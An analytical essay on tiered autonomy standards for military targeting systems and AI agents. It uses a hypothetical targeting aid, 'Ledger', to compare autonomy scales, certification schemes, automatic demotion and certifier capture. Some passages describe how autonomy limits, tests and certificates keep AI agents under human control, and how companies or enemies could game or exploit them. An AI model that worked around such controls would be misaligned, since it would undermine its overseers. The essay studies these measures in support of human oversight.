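If people agreed on a tiered standard, a ministry's order, a defence act and a treaty could all refer to the same set of levels. Such a standard sorts systems by how much they may do without a person acting, and attaches duties to each level, such as tests, approvals or records. Ledger's maker could then find out, before writing any code, how much evidence the next level of autonomy would require. The best-known scales of autonomy don't attach duties to their levels, because they were meant to describe machines rather than regulate them.

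### Scales that only describe

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the first influential scale in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the wording most people now use for its ten levels, the computer gives no help at level 1, suggests a single action at level 4, carries that action out after a person approves at level 5, and gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

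In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ledger gathers and analyses drone images almost alone, suggests one target at a time, and takes no part in firing. It would therefore be near the top of the scale for the first two functions, at about level 4 for choosing and at level 1 for carrying out, differences that a single number would hide.

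The engineering body SAE International defines the well-known levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Up to level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car can reach a safe stop without help, but only in conditions its maker has specified, and level 5 removes that restriction. The standard imposes no requirements, and the carmaker assigns the level. Even so, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents, cites these levels as an example of how regulation can be based on a scale. For weapons, the most useful feature of the levels is the specified conditions, which are equivalent to an operating envelope.

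The Defense Science Board, the advisory panel that had examined the Patriot shootdowns, urged the Pentagon in 2012 to abandon levels of autonomy. It objected that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may control one function while the computer performs another alone, and that this division of work can change between phases of a mission. The board also said that engineers who treated the levels as a roadmap had concentrated on the machine and neglected how people would work with it. The defence website War on the Rocks adds that writers who propose levels rarely agree on them.

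A standard should attach an autonomy level to a function under stated conditions, never to a product. An inspector can check whether a system complies with "Ledger may recommend armoured vehicles as targets, by day, inside the mapped zone", but would learn very little from "Ledger is a level 4 system". Lundgren and Wood make a similar case about definitions in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers everything from landmines to missile interceptors, so they propose a neutral base definition to which people add terms for the system and purpose they have in mind.

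### If-then rules for weapons

In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, proposed rules that prescribe a kind of human control for each use of a weapon. The "if" part of a rule covers the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. The "then" part requires one of five levels:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
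- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, while a person can stop it.
- L5: a program attacks without further human involvement.

The default is L1 or L2, and only an agreement among states can create an exception. States might accept L3 for targets that planners chose in advance, where the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed, or for places without civilians, such as the high seas. L4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx. L5 is ruled out unless the time and area are so narrow that the operator in effect chooses the target. Loitering, learning from data and working in a swarm are each a reason for stricter control.

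Amoroso and Tamburrini treat Britain's Brimstone missile as a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside an area that the operator has marked. The operator must believe that valid targets are there, or the missile is wasted, but nobody has chosen the particular vehicle it hits. They would therefore not exempt it. They point out that the original version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

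A state that wanted an exception would have to notify the other states and give its legal and ethical reasons. Each exception would cover a specific type of weapon and use, so a substantially different version would arguably need its own exception. At every level of autonomy, designers must give operators information they can understand and reasons for each suggestion, and armies must train operators to resist automation bias.

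The strict default matters most when states can't agree. The Red Cross would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest, which leaves open how to treat a weapon that nobody foresaw. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, that weapon would need L1 or L2 control until states agreed otherwise. A government that had joined the treaty and then blocked the talks would therefore also block any exception for its own weapons.

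Ledger would probably fail these rules if they covered it. It selects a vehicle and an officer approves the choice, which makes it L3. The default would require L2 because Ledger's targets move, it learned to recognise them from data, and people live near its zone. Ledger's maker could comply by showing five vehicles at once and letting the officer pick, but an officer who always picked the top one would be checking no more than before. The levels specify who acts, but finding out whether that person is really checking would require something like a planted-error test.

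### Certificates for AI agents

Much of the recent work on autonomy levels concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver is involved only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for something consequential, and an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. Feng and colleagues regard the level as a design decision, since a very capable agent can still stop and ask before each step.

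An outside body would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but limited to the claim that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The certifier would then run private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change.

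One proposed test assigns an agent's autonomy level by how much human help it needs. Evaluators first run the agent with no help, then gradually add help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that fails alone because it stops to ask permission could get the same level as one that fails because it is incompetent and never asks, although the second is much more dangerous. A certifier would also have to check what the agent does when nobody answers.

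### The 2026 schemes

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), rates a system's capability from C1 to C5 and its permission from A1 to A5. Capability sets only an upper bound on permission, so a better model does not by itself justify a looser limit, although this is a common argument for loosening one. Starting from that bound, the company checks whether the risk is acceptable and lowers the permission level until it is. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task, the company has to redesign the system.

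At A3, agents may act only if a person approves the action, someone can reverse it, or other measures limit the harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that edits stored code, whose changes people can undo, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a colonel's approval does not make artillery fire reversible.

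The ExxonMobil scheme's weakness is that the company judges its own risk. Several other proposals rely more on test results. In *Soei* (2026), a scheme for agents that write software, an agent gains a level of autonomy for one class of tasks when its test scores reach a set threshold. It loses the level automatically if later results are worse, for instance after a model upgrade. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) adjusts autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic. This fits the principle that limits should be easier to tighten than to loosen.

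*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has five tiers and a separate "unprofiled" status for agents about which nobody can yet make a reliability claim. A supplier's certificate isn't enough to place an agent in a tier; the agent's behaviour in use has to confirm the placement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) requires more evidence as the risk rises. Critical uses, such as clinical AI, require a formal safety analysis, independent attempts to make the system fail and, where the law provides for it, a regulator's approval. The paper notes, in its comparison with established standards, that nobody has yet validated its approach empirically.

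*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes the most dynamic of these schemes. It has levels from A0 to A4, and distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. In one experiment, the owner of a trading agent set a ceiling of $30,000 per order. The tests justified letting the agent place orders of up to $10,000 by itself, at A3. Then the market entered a state that the tests had not covered. The test results were still valid but no longer applied, so the software cut the agent to A1, where it could only propose orders of up to $1,000. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's authority. In another experiment, the software rejected an order that it had authorised before such a change.

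For Ledger, the equivalent would be the first snow of winter. If the tests covered only bare ground, Ledger would stop making proposals when the snow fell, and acceptances that officers had given an hour earlier on another slope would be void even if they had not expired. Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious one cut the agent to A1, while the more tolerant one left it at A3 with a limit of $5,000. The level therefore depends on how much risk somebody chooses to accept, as well as on the evidence.

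These experiments are weaker evidence than a trial in real use would be. Shajari wrote both the software and the tests, used a simulated broker, and fed the changes in directly, so the results don't show how often the software would detect a change by itself. Shajari has also applied for patents in this area.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions for AI agents in Brazil's armed forces based on the type of work. Agents get the most freedom in administrative work, where they may gather data and write reports. In strategic work they produce analyses, and in operational work they may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. In tactical work they may give only alerts and suggestions. People keep direct control of anything that affects a weapon, and no agent may carry out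 an attack by itself.

This is easy to apply because an officer knows which kind of work is under way. But it would allow the use of Ledger no matter how many proposals it made per hour. Braga and colleagues would use a simulated exercise to measure how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its proposals. Like any override rate, those figures would need to be read alongside an independent count of errors.

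| Scheme | Who assigns the level | On what evidence | Main duties | What reopens the decision | Ledger's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | States, by agreement | Mission, place and way of working, with legal and ethical reasons | Human choice, approval or supervision; training | A state's request for an exception | L3 of L1–L5 |
| Feng and colleagues | An outside certifier | The developer's case and the certifier's tests | The agent stays at or below its level | A change to the agent or its environment | L4 of L1–L5 |
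| Zheng and colleagues | The company that uses the agent | Capability and risk assessments | Approval, reversibility or limits fixed in advance | The company's own decision | A2 of A1–A5 |
| *Soei* | Whoever sets the test thresholds | Test scores and results in use | People review every change, the doubtful ones or a sample | Worse results | L0 of L0–L4 |
| Shajari | Software, below the owner's ceiling | Test results that still apply | Lower limits and human approval | A change that affects the evidence or policy | A1 of A0–A4 |
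| Braga and colleagues | The armed forces | The type of use | A commander's approval; human control of weapons | A different type of use | Tactical |

The last column is approximate because most of these schemes weren't written for targeting, but the same tool still ranks at the bottom of one scale and near the top of another. A contract limit of "nothing above level 3" is therefore meaningless unless the contract names the scale.

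### An illustrative table

A standard for targeting could start from four questions about each function. How bad is the worst likely result of an error? Can anyone undo it? How long does a person have to step in? How strong is the evidence that the system works? The table below is an invented example of how the answers might combine. Evidence counts as strong if tests of the current version, in the conditions of use, support the failure rate that the ministry has accepted. If the system relies on a human check, a recent test with planted errors must also indicate that the check works.

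| Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | With strong evidence | With weak evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time or money | Yes | Any | Acts alone; staff audit a sample | Acts after approval | Fuel scheduling |
| Lost time or money | No | Enough to stop it | Acts under supervision; keeps a log | Recommends only | Ordering spare parts |
| Death | Until someone orders the strike | Enough to examine each case | Recommends; planted errors, a capped workload and outside audits | Shows data without recommendations | Ledger, original settings |
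| Death | No | Enough only to stop the system | Acts under supervision, against objects only, away from civilians; outside tests and engagement records | Does not act | Missile-defence gun at sea |
| Death | No | None | Attacks only a target that a person has chosen | Does not attack | Drone hunting vehicles near a town |

Ledger has passed 300 daytime trials without an error, and officers have four minutes to review each daytime proposal. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 planted errors. Ledger may then recommend targets by day. At dusk it has passed only 30 trials, so it may show images but not propose targets, as its written limit requires outside its envelope. If a staff officer lowers the threshold and leaves only 30 seconds for each proposal, nobody has time to examine them. Ledger then belongs with the systems that leave no time to step in, and it must stop proposing new targets until the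 queue is shorter.

The Phalanx gun's place in the table is also fairly clear. Nobody has time to examine an incoming missile, but the crew can switch off the automatic mode, so the gun may fire under supervision if the Navy's test records are good. There is usually more time against a small boat, so a person should approve the shot, which is how Phalanx already works. This match with current practice is only weak support for the table, because anyone who built one would adjust it until it fit Phalanx.

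Suppose the drone has no data link and searches the roads beside a town for military vehicles. After launch, nobody can correct it if a bus appears or a family has borrowed an old army truck. It is permitted to attack only a vehicle that a person has chosen. Its maker might present 300 trials without a failure on open ground and ten among houses, but ten such trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25 percent.

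It still takes judgment to decide whether the drone's place in the table should be the same if it had passed 10,000 trials among houses. One reason to keep it there is that people near a town behave differently from day to day, so old trials may stop applying without anyone noticing. That justifies caution, but it doesn't prove that the drone would do more harm than the alternative. If the brigade would otherwise shell the same road with artillery, the drone might kill fewer people. The table can't settle this, because it rates each system alone and leaves out the harm that would follow if the system did nothing. The same omission affects the gun, because a captain who leaves it in manual mode to protect an airliner may lose the ship.

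The categories also require judgment in borderline cases. Like the matrix in the US system-safety standard, the table treats one death and 150 deaths alike. "Away from civilians" could mean 500 metres or five kilometres. A drone may lose its data link halfway through a flight, and the Defense Science Board's objection implies that the ministry would have to classify the parts of the flight before and after the loss separately. The table is useful mainly because it makes people argue about these points before the system is in use, when they can still run another test.

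### Designing to the edge of a tier

If the standard requires three minutes for each proposal, Ledger's maker will design for exactly three minutes. This is not a serious problem if the ministry derived that figure from trials. A company that adds two more images to qualify for a tier is making the kind of change the standard was meant to encourage.

A worse problem arises when a company follows a standard's wording but defeats its purpose. It could sell one program that proposes targets and another that fires at anything marked "accepted", and let the customer write the ten lines of code that join them. A regulator can address this by classifying the whole chain, from sensor to weapon, according to its effect.

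Governments can exploit definitions too. Lundgren and Wood recall that Britain's defence ministry used to define an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". This definition was so demanding that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons.

Another remedy is to base tiers on results, such as the share of planted errors that officers catch, because results are harder to fake than features. But a brigade can still score well by luck. Officers who catch 80 percent of errors on average have about a 5 percent chance of catching at least 45 of 50 in one test. If the brigade may take the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 39 percent. The testers therefore have to come from outside the brigade and count every attempt.

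### Labels that go stale

Ledger's maker retrains it every two weeks, so a label that applies to only one version would need 26 renewals a year. Automatic demotion is the best solution. Each new version would start at a lower level until it passed the standard tests, and a bad audit would lower the level immediately, so people would have to act only to raise it again.

This lets an enemy get a system demoted by making it look unreliable, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. If enemy soldiers learned that ten wrong proposals in an audit would restrict Ledger, they could park convincing decoys in its zone a week before an offensive. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration before the software acts on ambiguous evidence. The right fallback depends on the system. Ledger can safely go back to showing images, but if a ship's gun switched to manual during a missile attack, the ship could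 be sunk. In that case, a demotion should only be a warning to the captain until the attack is over.

### Certifiers who depend on the certified

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profits or companies could issue certificates. If the developer chooses and pays the certifier, a strict certifier will lose customers. Public agencies can come to depend on industry too. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

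There is good evidence that payment rules matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A ministry could assign Ledger's certifiers in the same way. Finding enough of them would be harder, since few people understand targeting software, hold a security clearance and don't hope to work for a company that makes such software.

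A buyer can also refuse to rely on the certificate alone, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. For Ledger, the army's monthly audit of 100 random proposals would show whether the system still belonged in its tier. The army's audit has its own bias, but it differs from the certifier's, so a false result would go undetected only if both checks missed it.

### Secrecy

An outsider can't check a system's autonomy tier if its test results, failure rate and operating envelope are all secret. Armies have to hide a limit's exact terms from the enemy, but publishing the tier itself reveals little. An army could disclose that Ledger may recommend but not fire, along with the date an outside body last tested it.

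Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states tell each other which weapons they want to exempt from strict control, and why. They also take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement. A treaty organisation could request these records when there was enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. This protects routine operations because the records of ordinary strikes stay private. However, survivors often have the best evidence of a wrong strike, and they may not know whether software was involved. The threshold for a request should therefore depend on the harm, without requiring survivors to show that a machine chose the target.

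Countries can introduce national checks without waiting for a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the US directive lets senior officials override its policy, so a weapon that fails a review today could pass after a change of rules. If a government told an outside body with security clearance each time it loosened a limit, that body could also ask for the tests used to justify a change of tier and establish whether the weapon had improved or only the rule had changed.
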